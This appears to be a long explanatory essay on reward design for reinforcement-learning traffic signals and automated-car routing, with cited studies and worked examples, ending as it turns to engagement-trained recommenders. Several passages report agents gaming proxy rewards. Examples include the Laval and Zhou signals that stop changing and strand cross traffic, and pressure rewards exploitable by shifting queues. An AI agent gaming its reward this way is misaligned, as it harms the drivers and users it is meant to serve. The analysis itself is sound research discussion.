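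In *Control of traffic light timing using decentralized deep reinforcement learning*, Maske, Chu and Kalabić (2020) penalised large delays more than proportionally, because they wanted to avoid policies that greatly delay a few drivers for a small benefit to the majority. In a simulation of 30 junctions in Monaco, the average trip took 152 seconds with their agents and 196 seconds under a rule that gives green to the phase with the most approaching vehicles. Most drivers gained, but a small minority still had longer trips than under the rule.

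The same reward also has a cap that works in the opposite direction. During training, the agents kept trying to clear hopeless jams and learned little from it, so Maske and colleagues capped the penalty at each junction at the equivalent of about ten delayed vehicles. Training then became steady, but once a junction reaches the cap, further delay there does not increase its agent's penalty.

If one driver waits three minutes longer and 50 others save ten seconds each, total delay falls, so starvation is not always reward hacking.

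Pedestrians and bus passengers are worse off because these rewards, like average speed, count only vehicles. A queue-length agent scores better by letting three cars go before one full bus, and it gets no reward for giving pedestrians more than the minimum crossing time that the controller enforces. Koohy and colleagues raise a similar point about heavy lorries, which emit much more than cars when they accelerate from a stop. A reward that treats all vehicles alike gives the agent no incentive to stop lorries less often than cars.

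### A queue that blocks the junction behind it

Spillback occurs when a queue fills its road and blocks the junction behind it. An agent can cause spillback by doing well on a local reward, as an invented example shows.

Suppose junction A lets 12 main-road cars and 8 cross-street cars through in each signal cycle, and its reward is throughput. The main-road cars drive on to junction B, which can pass only 8 of them per cycle. The road between the junctions holds 20 cars.

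At first, A scores 20 per cycle. Each cycle, four more cars enter the road than leave it, so the road is full after five cycles. After that, A can send on only 8 main-road cars per cycle, as B frees space for them. Other drivers still enter the junction on green and get stuck in the middle. If the stuck cars halve the cross-street flow to 4, A passes only 12 cars per cycle. If A had held the main road to 8 cars per cycle from the start, it would have kept passing 16 in total.

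| Cars that A has passed | After 5 cycles | After 10 cycles | After 40 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing up to 12 main-road cars | 100 | 160 | 520 |
| Holding the main road to 8 | 80 | 160 | 640 |

Even the early lead benefits nobody, because B passes 8 main-road cars per cycle either way. The extra cars counted at A have only moved from the queue before A to the queue before B.

If an agent must choose one of these two settings and keep it, releasing 12 cars gains four cars per cycle for five cycles, then loses four per cycle permanently. Holding back gives the higher return when γ⁵ is greater than one half, where γ is the discount factor per cycle, so γ must be above 0.87. With a 90-second cycle and a decision every five seconds, that is about 0.992 per decision. Schumacher and colleagues used 0.99 with five-second decisions, which would be slightly too low here, although their single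 junction had no neighbour to block it.

An agent that can change its release rate and observe the road ahead has an easier task. It can release 12 cars per cycle until the road is nearly full and then switch to 8. An agent that observes only its incoming lanes cannot tell when to switch.

In this example a local agent can learn to hold back because the queue eventually blocks its own junction. Suppose a side street without signals, C, crosses the road between A and B. The queue blocks C after five cycles, and the stretch between C and A can hold all the cars that arrive during the rest of the rush hour. Half the traffic on the side street can no longer cross, but A still scores 20 per cycle until the evening. Holding back would lower its score to 16.

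A higher discount factor does not help in this case, because A's rewards would not include the loss at C even if future cars counted in full. A longer horizon can correct the first version of the example, where A's objective covers too short a time, but in the second version the objective covers too small an area, and the loss at C is an externality.

### When separate agents are good enough

If spillback is what links the junctions, agents with local rewards might do no harm as long as no road fills up. In *Toward Dependency Dynamics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) claim to prove that, without spillback, separate agents can achieve the same total return as one agent that controls every signal.

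Their proof assumes that what happens next at each junction depends only on that junction's own traffic and lights. If this is true, the value of a joint decision is the sum of the separate values,

Q(s₁, s₂, a₁, a₂) = Q₁(s₁, a₁) + Q₂(s₂, a₂)

and the best joint decision is simply the best decision at each junction.

The mathematics is sound, but the assumption is too strong for neighbouring junctions. Even on an uncrowded road, the cars that one signal releases can reach the next one together, and they all have to wait if it is red. The first signal's timing therefore affects the second signal's queue. The theorem is exact only for junctions so far apart, or so differently used, that they exchange hardly any traffic.

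Zhang and colleagues tested a method that trains two agents jointly when spillback occurs and separately when it does not. The two simulated junctions were 300 metres apart. In the setting with the most spillback, their method reached a reward of about −18,000, compared with about −21,000 for ordinary independent agents. The comparison does not isolate the effect of joint training, because their method also replays the most informative past experiences more often. They report that their method did better even in the setting without spillback, where their theorem implies that the only disadvantage of independent training is slower learning.

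Song, Eder and colleagues (2026) test local rewards more directly in *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors*. They simulated a main road with three junctions and trained two kinds of controller. The first was a central agent that observed all the traffic and received the negative of the total queue as its reward. The second used a separate agent for each junction, which observed only that junction's incoming lanes and received the negative of that junction's queue.

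Song and colleagues first measured each controller's capacity region, the set of traffic demands it can serve without queues growing indefinitely. Outside this region, average travel time is a poor measure of performance because it depends mainly on how long the simulation runs. Both kinds of learned controller, the central agent and the separate agents, had substantially larger capacity regions than MaxPressure, a classical rule that compares queues before and after the junction. Song and colleagues then compared travel times in busy traffic that all the learned controllers could serve. The central agent always produced the shortest travel times, but those of the separate agents were only slightly longer.

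A further experiment shows that the junctions affected one another. Song and colleagues gave 13 junctions in a row identical copies of one local policy and counted the cars that drove the whole length without stopping. At a single junction, 93 per cent of cars passed without a stop. If the junctions were independent, about 39 per cent (0.93¹³) would pass all 13 without stopping. With junctions 700 metres apart, 57 per cent did. Cars released together by one signal tended to reach the next when they could pass without stopping, although no agent received a reward for this. The result contradicts Zhang and colleagues' assumption that junctions are independent, but it supports their practical conclusion because separate agents did well.

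The test conditions favoured local rewards. All cars went straight on, each road had one lane per direction, and the travel-time comparison excluded demand levels that at least one learned controller could not serve. Harmful spillback is most likely at those excluded levels.

Studies of more realistic road layouts provide similar evidence. RESCO, a set of benchmark tasks published by Ault and Sharon in 2021, includes the Ingolstadt network. According to Koohy and colleagues, Ault and Sharon found that a method with higher-level coordinating agents performed about as well as deep Q-learning but took much longer to train. Koohy and colleagues' agents also learned separately, and with rewards based on waiting time they beat MOVA even in heavy traffic. Adding the waits at neighbouring junctions to the reward worsened the results in their experiments.

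Purely local control may lose more as the network grows. Lin and colleagues gave their agents information about distant junctions but kept the rewards local. On the network with 196 junctions, the average trip time fell from 953 to 803 seconds, while on the six other data sets it fell by about 2 per cent or less. Because the rewards did not change, this is only indirect evidence about the effect of local rewards.

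### When the whole network is congested

Laval and Zhou (2020), in *Congested Urban Networks Tend to be Insensitive to Signal Settings*, question whether signal settings matter much once a city is congested. They simulated street grids that wrap round at the edges, so the number of cars stayed constant, and had drivers turn at random. They measured the average flow at each level of traffic under three rules, which gave green to the longest queue, the shortest queue or a randomly chosen direction.

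In extreme congestion, all three rules produced the same flow on every grid. In roughly two-thirds of cases, random lights began to match the longest-queue rule in only moderate congestion. The effect was strongest on grids whose blocks are short relative to the duration of the green light, because these roads fill up most easily.

If no signal policy changes the flow, a local reward cannot reduce it either, so a badly designed agent can do only limited harm in a city that is already gridlocked. However, the simulation fixes the number of cars, so it cannot show whether a policy lets the streets fill up. In the example above, junction A causes harm by filling a road that could have stayed clear.

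Congestion also harmed training for agents with local rewards. Laval and Zhou rewarded an agent for the flow through its own junction, relative to the average flow under the longest-queue rule, and then copied its policy to every other junction. Agents trained in light traffic learned to serve the longest queue, but those trained in heavy congestion learned to serve the shortest, which is the worst of the three rules in most conditions. Even agents that started with a good policy usually got worse with further training in congestion. Laval and Zhou therefore advise researchers to discard data from congested periods.

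The researchers do not know why this happens. If the agent's choices made no difference, one would expect it to choose at random. The agents could observe the roads leading away from the junction, so they could have learned not to block them, but they did not. Short-sightedness may have contributed, because the training rule credits each decision only with the flow in the period immediately after it. It cannot be the whole explanation, because a standard algorithm with more foresight, tested in a version of the simulation that prevented spillback, also failed to learn a sensible policy in congestion.

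On some grids with short blocks and few turning cars, the agents found a policy that beat the longest-queue rule, in which the lights stopped changing. The streets with a permanent green carried enough traffic to raise the average flow, while every car on the other streets stood at a permanent red. A shortest-queue rule can produce the same pattern, because a street with a green light empties and keeps the green by having the shortest queue.

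This comes close to a signal agent gaming its reward. The agents did increase flow, which they were rewarded for, but no city would accept the result. Like average speed at the ramp, average flow does not reflect how long the stranded cars have been waiting. The policy's advantage also depends on how the simulated drivers behave. It disappeared when Laval and Zhou ran the same policy with at least 30 per cent of cars turning at each junction.

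### Simulator rules and real streets

A simulator's rules can make a bad policy look good. Koohy and colleagues found that SUMO's trip statistics exclude cars that have not arrived when the simulation ends. A signal that strands its slowest drivers can therefore appear to outperform one that eventually gets them to their destinations. The researchers limited the extra traffic in their experiments to 50 per cent partly for this reason. The rule distorted their evaluation but not the training, because the agents' rewards were based on measurements at the junctions. An agent trained to reduce SUMO's average trip time, however, could learn to strand drivers.

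The definition of waiting leaves a similar gap. Lin and colleagues' queue counts include only vehicles moving slower than 0.1 metres per second, so a line of cars creeping forward at walking pace scores the same as an empty road. Maske and colleagues' delay measure closes this gap because it compares each car's speed with the speed of free-flowing traffic. It also registers a slowdown before a queue forms.

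All these comparisons between rewards took place in simulators. Koohy and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the adaptive systems on the market did not use reinforcement learning. In 2026, Song and colleagues still named two obstacles to using learned signals on real streets: the agents have to cope with traffic unlike any in their training, and they should work on new road networks without being trained from scratch.

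Results also vary between training runs, which matters because a city would install the result of one run, not the average of 20. In heavy traffic, the best reward in the Ingolstadt experiments gave average waits of 73 to 108 seconds in the middle half of its runs. The second-best reward had almost the same median, but its range was 80 to 200 seconds. MOVA's waits were longer but stayed between 214 and 228 seconds.

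## Making traffic agents count the delay they cause elsewhere

A signal agent scored on its own junction ignores the delay it causes at others, and a driver who picks the quickest route ignores the delay to everyone else on it. Researchers have tried several ways of including this delay in each agent's reward. For signals, most of these methods are rough approximations. Route choice is easier because, in a small road network, it is possible to calculate exactly how much one driver delays the others.

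### A free road that makes everyone late

Suppose 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city every morning by a northern or a southern route. The northern route starts on a narrow road, which takes T/100 minutes when T drivers use it, and ends on a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has the same two types of road in the opposite order. The drivers split evenly, so each narrow road carries 2,000 of them and every trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

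The city then opens a link from the middle of the northern route to the middle of the southern one that takes practically no time to cross. Drivers can now use both narrow roads and avoid both wide ones. A narrow road takes at most 40 minutes, even with all 4,000 drivers on it, so it is always faster than a wide road. Everyone therefore takes the two narrow roads, and every trip now lasts 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. No driver can save time by switching back to a wide road alone, because that trip would take 85 minutes.

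This is Braess's paradox, named after the mathematician Dietrich Braess, who described it in 1968. The drivers measure their own trips correctly, so a better measure of travel time would not help them, but they leave out the delay they cause others. If one of the 4,000 stays at home, each of the remaining 3,999 saves a hundredth of a minute on each narrow road, which adds up to about 80 minutes. The absent driver also saves 80 minutes, so the total falls by about 160 minutes, twice what a driver counts when deciding whether to travel.

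### Tolls equal to the delay

Economists' remedy is a marginal-cost toll, a charge equal to the delay that one more driver causes everyone else. On a narrow road with T drivers, one more adds a hundredth of a minute to each of the T trips, or T/100 minutes in all. The right toll happens to equal the travel time on the road, so the travel time and toll together come to 2T/100 minutes for each driver who pays it.

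Total travel time is lowest when an extra driver adds as much to it on a narrow road as on a wide one. That means 2T/100 = 45, so T = 2,250 and the toll on each narrow road is worth 22.5 minutes. Driving a narrow road also takes 22.5 minutes, so with the toll it is equivalent to the 45 minutes on a wide road, and no driver gains by switching.

| | Drivers on each narrow road | Trip times in minutes | Average |
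|---|---|---|---|
| No link | 2,000 | 65 for everyone | 65 |
| Link, no tolls | 4,000 | 80 for everyone | 80 |
| Link and tolls | 2,250 | 67.5 for 3,500 drivers, 45 for 500 | 64.7 |

The average combines unequal travel times. With tolls, most drivers travel for 67.5 minutes, slightly longer than before the link existed, while 500 drivers have a very quick trip. If the toll is counted as lost time, every driver loses the equivalent of 90 minutes, which is worse than the 80-minute jam. Drivers are better off only if the city returns the revenue, an equal share of which is worth about 25 minutes to each of them.

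### The same charge without money

Routing software does not need a toll, because its designer can write the cost to others into its reward. The difference reward does this by comparing the total reward G with what it would have been without agent i:

D = G(all) − G(all without i)

Let G be minus the total travel time of all drivers. Removing driver i takes away that driver's own trip and also the delay that the trip caused, so

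D = −(own travel time) − (extra travel time caused to others)

On a narrow road with T drivers, each of these terms is about T/100. The difference reward therefore penalises each driver by the same amount as the travel time plus the toll, but nobody pays any money.

In the 80-minute jam, a driver who considers only travel time compares 80 minutes on the two narrow roads with 85 minutes on one narrow and one wide road, and stays on the narrow roads. Under the difference reward, the narrow roads score −160, while the mixed route scores −125 because it takes 85 minutes and delays others by only 40. The driver therefore switches, and total travel time falls by 35 minutes.

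The two figures agree because G(all without i) is the same whichever route driver i takes, so any change of route that raises D raises G by the same amount. Wolpert and Tumer (2002), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, proved this for a general version of the difference reward. They named it the "wonderful life utility", after the Frank Capra film in which a man sees the world as it would be if he had never lived.

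They also warned against the shortcut of checking that the agents' rewards add up to the total. In the Braess example, the drivers' individual travel times add up exactly to the total travel time, yet selfish routing still produces the jam. The same can happen when each signal minimises its own share of the city's delay.

### Why one shared reward is too noisy

A designer who wants to reduce total travel time could reward every agent with the system-wide objective, G. This also aligns each agent's interest with the total, and it doesn't require estimating what traffic would be like without that agent. But an agent can hardly tell from G what its own choice contributed.

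Suppose all 4,000 drivers normally use both narrow roads, but each tries one of the other routes at random on one day in ten. About 400 drivers then take another route on any given day, with a standard deviation of about 19. At these traffic levels, one driver's switch to another route cuts total travel time by about 31 minutes, but random variation in how many others switch changes the total by nearly 600 minutes from day to day. A driver who learned only from the total would need thousands of days to be reasonably sure which route was better.

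The difference reward removes nearly all of this noise, because most of what the others do affects G(all) and G(all without i) equally. In the same example, the reward is about −152 on the narrow roads and −121 on the alternative, and each figure varies by less than half a minute from day to day. An agent could therefore tell which route has the higher reward after trying each one once.

Counting the delay a driver causes elsewhere requires knowing what would have happened without that driver. This takes one line of arithmetic in the Braess network, but in a city it takes a simulation for every agent, or an approximation.

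### Teaching routers and cars to consider others

Wolpert and Tumer tested the idea on simulated computer networks of five to eighteen routers, which forward packets of data much as junctions pass on cars. The usual method sends each packet along the path with the lowest cost for that packet. They compared this with routers that learned from an approximate difference reward. On one network with heavy traffic, adding a single link raised the average cost per packet from 72.0 to 87.4 under the usual method, but only from 72.3 to 73.4 with the learning routers. In the worst case, costs were 32 per cent higher under the usual method.

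In these comparisons, however, an exact calculation using the loads on the whole network replaced the learners' choices about half the time, as a stand-in for a better learning method. Without it, the learners did about as well as cheapest-path routing on that network and worse on a larger one. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for the reward than for the claim that simple agents can learn from it.

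Car owners may object to taking a detour for the common good, which is not a concern when routing packets. Tumer, Welch and Agogino (2008), in *Aligning social welfare and agent preferences to alleviate traffic congestion*, simulated drivers who each had a preferred arrival time. Drivers who pursued a modified goal did well on the city's objective and also scored better on their own original measure of timeliness than drivers who pursued that measure directly. The Braess example shows how this can happen. If all 4,000 drivers follow the difference reward, each trip takes at most 67.5 minutes instead of 80. But each of the 3,500 drivers on the slower routes could still save 22.5 minutes by ignoring that reward and switching to the faster route.

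More recently, in *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) simulated 12 human drivers and 10 automated cars that learn, on a small network with two routes. When each automated car's reward also counted the delay it caused others, average trip times fell from 62–66 seconds to 57–59 seconds for the automated cars, and from 64–70 seconds to 51–52 seconds for the human drivers.

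On this network, though, the best route for each car is also the best for everyone, so there was no conflict to resolve. The extra term helped the cars learn faster. On the real street layout of Saint-Arnoult, where the two goals differ, the total travel time of 111 vehicles fell from 27,494 to 27,489 seconds, well within the variation between runs.

Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, ran a harder test on simulated networks of Ingolstadt and of Provins in France. Human drivers first learned their routes over 300 simulated days. Automated cars then replaced some of them and trained for 10,000 days with the reward

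r = −(own travel time) − β × (extra travel time caused to others)

When β is 0 the cars are selfish, and when β is 1 their reward equals the difference reward. The table shows how much average travel time in Ingolstadt changed from the days before automation once 40 per cent of the 1,035 cars were automated.

| Weight on others' delay | Human-driven cars | Automated cars | All cars |
|---|---|---|---|
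| β = 0 | 1.7% longer | 3.7% shorter | 0.5% shorter |
| β = 0.1 | 1.1% longer | 3.8% shorter | 0.9% shorter |
| β = 0.2 | about 1.0% longer | about 2.5% shorter | about 0.4% shorter |

Selfish routing here is an externality, since the automated cars gained partly at human drivers' expense. It is not reward hacking, because the average trip was still shorter than with human drivers alone. Giving others' delay a small weight in the automated cars' objective removed about a third of the harm to human drivers. Psarou and colleagues report that the automated cars also benefited, but that gain is only 0.05 percentage points, far smaller than the standard deviation of about 0.7 across three runs.

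In theory, a weight of β = 1 should give the best total, but in Ingolstadt the total was already getting worse at 0.2, and in Provins a weight of 1 also made it worse. One possible reason is that removing a single car from a detailed simulation slightly changes the trips of a thousand others, partly at random, so the measured delay is noisy and a high β amplifies the noise. Another is that the theory rules out harm only when one agent changes its route and the others keep theirs, so four hundred cars learning at once can still settle on a poor combination of routes. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

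Calculating the social reward for about 414 automated cars over 10,000 training days took about 4.1 million extra simulations. The researchers then gave the reward only to the 40 per cent of automated cars whose route choices seemed to affect total travel time most. This cut the extra simulations to about 2.5 million, including those needed to choose the cars, and kept about two-thirds of the benefit to human drivers.

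The considerate cars lost time by reducing delays for others. When only the most influential 10 per cent had the social reward, their trips were 0.2 per cent longer than before automation, while those of the selfish automated cars were 4.2 per cent shorter. A buyer given the choice would therefore pick the selfish setting.

The human drivers in these simulations also stopped adjusting their routes once the automated cars arrived. In reality, they would move onto any road the automated cars left free. Suppose 1,600 of the 4,000 drivers in the Braess example have automated cars that follow the difference reward, and the other 2,400 drive themselves. The humans stay on the two narrow roads, and the automated cars split between the northern and southern routes, which puts 3,200 cars on each narrow road. The humans' trips take 64 minutes and the automated cars' trips take 77. Compared with the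 jam, the humans save 16 minutes and the owners of the automated cars save three, and any of those owners could save 13 more by switching to selfish routing.

### Sharing rewards between neighbouring signals

A city owns its signals, so there is no private buyer whose interests could conflict with the network's. But "without agent i" is harder to define for a signal, because removing the lights would leave an uncontrolled junction. One option is to compare the total reward with what it would be if that junction ran on a fixed timetable. This still requires a separate simulation for every junction, so researchers mostly use substitutes that need less computation.

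The simplest is to add the neighbours' rewards to the agent's own. *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Large-scale Traffic Signal Control* (2019) weights them by distance:

R = (own reward) + α × (rewards one junction away) + α² × (rewards two junctions away) + …

When α is 0, each agent's reward depends only on its own junction, and when α is 1, every agent receives the same network-wide reward. Values in between give less weight to rewards from more distant junctions, much as the discount factor gives less weight to later rewards.

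Sharing rewards in this way can correct a signal that gains throughput by filling the next road. Suppose a signal must let through four fewer cars per cycle to keep its queue from blocking a neighbour, which would otherwise lose five. Holding cars back increases the signal's total reward when 5α is greater than 4, so α must be above 0.8. If the blocked junction is two steps away, α must be above 0.89. If the queue blocks a side street that has no signal or detector, no value of α helps because there is no reward to share.

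Raising α makes the reward noisy again, because a neighbour's reward reflects everything that happens at that junction, including a breakdown or a football match that the agent had nothing to do with. *Large-Scale Traffic Signal Control Using a Novel Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a similar weight and describes the same trade-off. An agent may damage the wider network if the weight is 0, but a weight of 1 leaves it unable to identify which part of the result it caused.

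Cars released now may not reach the next signal for a minute, so the neighbour's current reward reflects earlier decisions. *Learning Scalable Multi-Agent Coordination by Spatial Differentiation for Traffic Signal Control* (2020) therefore adds changes in the neighbours' future rewards, again discounted by distance.

The evidence on whether sharing rewards helps is mixed. The 2020 paper reports results as good as those of the best existing methods on several road networks. But when Koohy and colleagues added the waits at neighbouring junctions to the agents' rewards in the Ingolstadt simulation, traffic got worse.

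Designers can also coordinate agents by changing what each agent observes, without changing its reward. In *OAM*, Liang, Su and colleagues worked out that one signal's choice affects another's reward within a single decision step if a queue spills back, or if a car can drive the length of the road between them in one step. With ten-second steps and a speed limit of 50 kilometres per hour, the second condition applies to roads shorter than about 140 metres. To deal with spillback, they let each agent observe the roads leading out of its junction as well as those leading in.

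An agent that can see the road ahead still has no reason to prevent delays on a side street further on. The analysis also covers only one step at a time, so it leaves out cars that reach the next signal half a minute later.

The best-known comparison of independent and coordinated signals is *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Integrated Network of Adaptive Traffic Signal Controllers (MARLIN-ATSC)* (El-Tantawy, Abdulhai and Abdelgawad, 2013), which simulated 59 junctions in central Toronto during the morning rush hour. Average delay at the junctions fell by 27 per cent when each agent learned alone and by 39 per cent when agents coordinated with their neighbours. Travel times on the busiest routes fell by 15 and 26 per cent respectively.

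Agents that ignored their neighbours achieved more than two-thirds of the reduction in delay, which fits Song and colleagues' finding that separate agents often do well. Coordination still added a substantial gain, at least in the simulator.

### Pressure

Pressure is the queue waiting to enter a road minus the queue already on it. It can be measured locally at each signal, yet it includes information about the next junction. For each phase, the max-pressure rule adds up the pressures that the phase would relieve, weighted by how fast cars can flow, and gives green to the phase with the largest sum.

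Suppose 12 cars are waiting on the main road with 10 cars standing on the road ahead of them, while 8 cars are waiting on the cross street with an empty road ahead. A rule based on queue length would give the main road the green light. Max-pressure subtracts the number of cars ahead from the number waiting, which gives 2 for the main road and 8 for the cross street. It therefore gives the cross street the green light, which allows time for the queue ahead on the main road to clear.

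In 2013 the engineer Pravin Varaiya proved that the max-pressure rule will keep the queues in a network from growing without limit if any signal plan can. The rule needs no forecast of demand and no central computer.

The proof follows the sum of the squares of all queues. If one car moves from a queue of x cars to a queue of y cars, this sum changes by

(x − 1)² + (y + 1)² − x² − y² = −2(x − y) + 2

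The reduction depends on x − y, the pressure, so serving the largest total pressure shrinks the sum about as fast as any choice of lights can. When queues are long, a plan that can handle the demand would shrink the sum on average, so max-pressure does too.

The theorem concerns whether queues stay bounded, a weaker goal than short travel times. It also assumes that every road can hold an unlimited queue, which is not true of real roads. *MacLight* (Lee, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) lists unlimited lane capacity among the assumptions that hold back older control methods.

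Suppose 40 cars on the main road are waiting to enter a stretch that has room for 20 cars and is full. The pressure there is 40 minus 20, or 20. On the cross street, 15 cars are waiting with an empty road ahead, so the pressure is 15. The rule gives green to the main road, where no car can move. Pressure depends on the number of cars but not on the space left, so the rule fails when spillback makes coordination most important.

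The model behind the proof is idealised in other ways too. Song and colleagues found that learned controllers could serve substantially more traffic than MaxPressure, which the theorem seems to rule out. Part of the explanation may be that the model ignores the few seconds that real and simulated signals lose to yellow lights at every change.

PressLight, a learning method from 2019, used pressure as a reward, penalising each agent for the pressure at its junction. MPLight followed, with a single policy shared by all junctions. *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, a survey by Wei, Zheng and colleagues, reports that researchers have tested learned control on a simulated network of 2,510 signals, the scale for which MPLight was designed.

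The same survey says researchers have proved that a pressure reward is equivalent to minimising travel time across the network. Liang and colleagues disagree, saying that PressLight's proof shows that queues remain stable, but that nobody has strictly proved the link to travel time. Lin and colleagues argue that pressure can push training in the wrong direction.

Simple addition supports the sceptics. If a junction's pressure is all the cars queuing on its approaches minus all those queuing on its exits, a queue between two signals cancels out when pressure is added up over the network. It counts as plus for the signal in front of it and minus for the signal behind it. Only the queues at the edges of the network remain, so the agents could improve their combined reward by moving cars from the edge into a jam in the middle. Some versions of the reward ignore the sign of the pressure, but a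 junction with 20 cars stuck on every approach and 20 on every exit then scores as well as an empty one.

The max-pressure rule does not have this flaw, because it uses pressure only to choose which cars to release next. The flaw appears when an agent can learn any way of lowering pressure. Nobody seems to have checked whether this flaw explains the very long trips that the pressure reward produced on the network of 48 New York junctions.

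Lee and colleagues found another warning sign when they trained agents on several rewards in an Ingolstadt network and compared them with fixed-time signals.

| | Total waiting time | Queue |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure reward | 2,107 | 41 |
| Queue-length reward | 4,359 | 50 |
| Fixed timetable | 685 | 70 |
| Reward for reducing waiting time | 422 | 22 |

With the pressure reward, fewer cars were queuing than under the fixed timetable, but total waiting time was three times as long. A few drivers waiting at a red light for a very long time could produce this pattern. The results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 1,283 for waiting time under the pressure reward. Even so, an engineer who checked only the queues would have preferred the pressure reward to the timetable.

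### Combining local and network-wide learning

Local rewards are easy to learn from but leave out other people's delay, and the total reward includes everyone but is noisy. QCOMBO, which Zhang (2019), in *Integrating independent and centralized multi-agent reinforcement learning for traffic signal network optimization*, describes in detail, trains on both. Each agent n learns its own estimate Qₙ of the return from its local reward. A separate network learns Q, the return for the whole road system. Training then penalises any gap between the two:

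loss = local error + global error + λ × ½(Q − Σ kₙQₙ)²

The weights kₙ set the importance of each junction, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If one agent estimates a high return for a choice that harms the network, the weighted sum of local estimates exceeds Q, and training lowers the estimates. After training, each signal needs only its own local estimate to choose a phase.

Zhang's clearest test has two signals along a road that carries 700 vehicles an hour. The street crossing at the left signal carries ten an hour, and the one at the right signal carries 620. The left agent gets its best score by keeping the main road green nearly all the time, which sends a steady stream of cars to the already busy right junction. A second test used four signals with equal traffic on every road. The table gives the average queue after training, with the standard deviation over five runs in brackets.

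| | Two signals, uneven traffic | Four signals, even traffic |
|---|---|---|
| QCOMBO | 1.1 (1.0) | 1.8 (0.1) |
| COMA | 7.7 (8.5) | 2.1 (0.3) |
| QMIX | 16.9 (19.1) | 25.1 (32.1) |
| Independent Q-learning | 29.8 (23.0) | 23.9 (25.0) |
| Lights changing every 30 seconds | 27.6 (4.5) | 36.1 (0.0) |

COMA and QMIX both learn from the network-wide reward alone, but they divide credit differently. COMA compares the estimated total return from an agent's choice with the average over the other choices it could have made, holding the other agents' choices fixed. This is close to a difference reward, with a learned estimate in place of the extra simulations. QMIX combines the agents' separate estimates into one total. With four signals, COMA nearly matched QCOMBO, and QMIX did far worse. Assigning credit well may therefore matter as much as adding local rewards.

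QCOMBO's advantage may come largely from more stable training, so these results do not show that independent agents fail because each optimises only its own reward. When traffic is even, the agents' rewards conflict much less, yet independent learning still produced an average queue of 24 with a standard deviation of 25. A spread this wide suggests that some runs learned a good policy and others collapsed.

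The network-wide reward in QCOMBO is itself a proxy. Zhang set the weights kₙ with PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, which gives more weight to well-connected junctions. This makes sense if congestion spreads from the centre, but a minute of delay on the outskirts then counts for less than a minute downtown. If the weights do not match the city's priorities, agents that coordinate better will optimise the wrong total more effectively.

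### Holding cars outside a full district

All these methods try to improve how traffic moves once it is in the network. Laval and Zhou's simulations suggest that this stops working in severe congestion, where different signal rules produced the same flow. Limiting how many cars get in may then be more useful.

The reasoning uses the number of cars in a district, n, and the number of trips that finish there each minute, f(n). The number of cars changes at the rate

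dn/dt = (cars entering per minute) − f(n)

As the number of cars n grows, the number of finished trips f(n) rises at first, then falls once the cars get in one another's way. In 2008 Nikolas Geroliminis and Carlos Daganzo reported evidence from Yokohama that traffic across a whole district can follow a regular curve of this kind. As an invented example, let f(n) = n(8,000 − n)/160,000.

| Cars in the district | Trips finished per minute | Average minutes inside |
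|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 75 | 27 |
| 4,000 | 100 | 40 |
| 6,000 | 75 | 80 |

Signals on the district's edge can keep the number of cars inside at 4,000 by admitting no more than 100 a minute once it reaches that level. Suppose 6,000 cars want to be inside. If they all enter, each takes 80 minutes to get through. If the signals hold 2,000 of them at the edge, the last car waits 20 minutes and then takes 40 minutes to get through, so even its driver saves 20 minutes.

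The limit works only if the cars inside are spread fairly evenly. If most of the 4,000 are around a stadium, the streets there can jam while the district as a whole appears to have room.

At seven metres each, 2,000 waiting cars also fill 14 kilometres of lane, and the queue can block buses and drivers who never meant to enter the district. The delay at the boundary falls on people who commute from outside, since residents skip the queue. An agent rewarded only for trips finished in the district would have no incentive to keep the queue short. Its reward also has to penalise the time drivers spend waiting at the edge and the delay to everyone caught behind them.

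## Recommenders trained on clicks and watch time

Unlike a traffic simulator, a recommender cannot measure the true reward directly. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) notes that evidence of users' satisfaction is sparse and noisy and takes days or weeks to arrive. Clicks and viewing times are abundant and arrive within seconds. Large recommenders therefore train mostly on engagement, the recorded behaviour of their users.

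### From predictions to a ranking

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain et al., 2019) describes how YouTube chose videos at the time. One program picked a few hundred candidates from a catalogue of roughly 100 million. A neural network called the ranker then predicted how the user would respond to each candidate, such as how likely they were to click and how much engagement would follow. It combined these predictions into one score, and the highest-scoring videos went to the top of the page.

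A common way to combine predictions is a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(click) + w₂ × (expected minutes watched) + w₃ × P(reply) + …

Suppose a recommender ranks videos by giving 1 point for a click, 0.5 for each minute of viewing and 10 for a reply. A cookery video has a 20 per cent chance of a click, one expected minute of viewing and a 0.1 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.71. A video mocking a politician has a 10 per cent chance of a click, 0.6 expected minutes of viewing and a 4 per cent chance of a reply, so it scores 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.8 and ranks first. If a reply earned only 5 points, the cookery video would rank first, with 0.705 against 0.6.

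The predictions could be perfectly accurate in both cases. The order depends on the weights, which engineers typically adjust through A/B tests, where they show different versions of the ranking to random groups of users and keep the version that does best on the company's chosen metrics.

A ranker of this kind is usually trained by supervised learning, which rewards accurate predictions rather than extra clicks. The service as a whole still optimises engagement, because it shows the highest-scoring items and its engineers keep whichever version wins the test. Optimising a proxy can therefore go wrong without reinforcement learning. Many of the best-known complaints about recommenders, including clickbait on YouTube and angry posts on Facebook, concern supervised ranking under the same kind of metric.

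### Where companies use reinforcement learning

*RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Pinterest, says that reinforcement learning is still rare in recommenders of this size because converting an existing system is expensive and risky, and an agent cannot easily explore hundreds of millions of items. A few large companies have nevertheless published accounts of using it.

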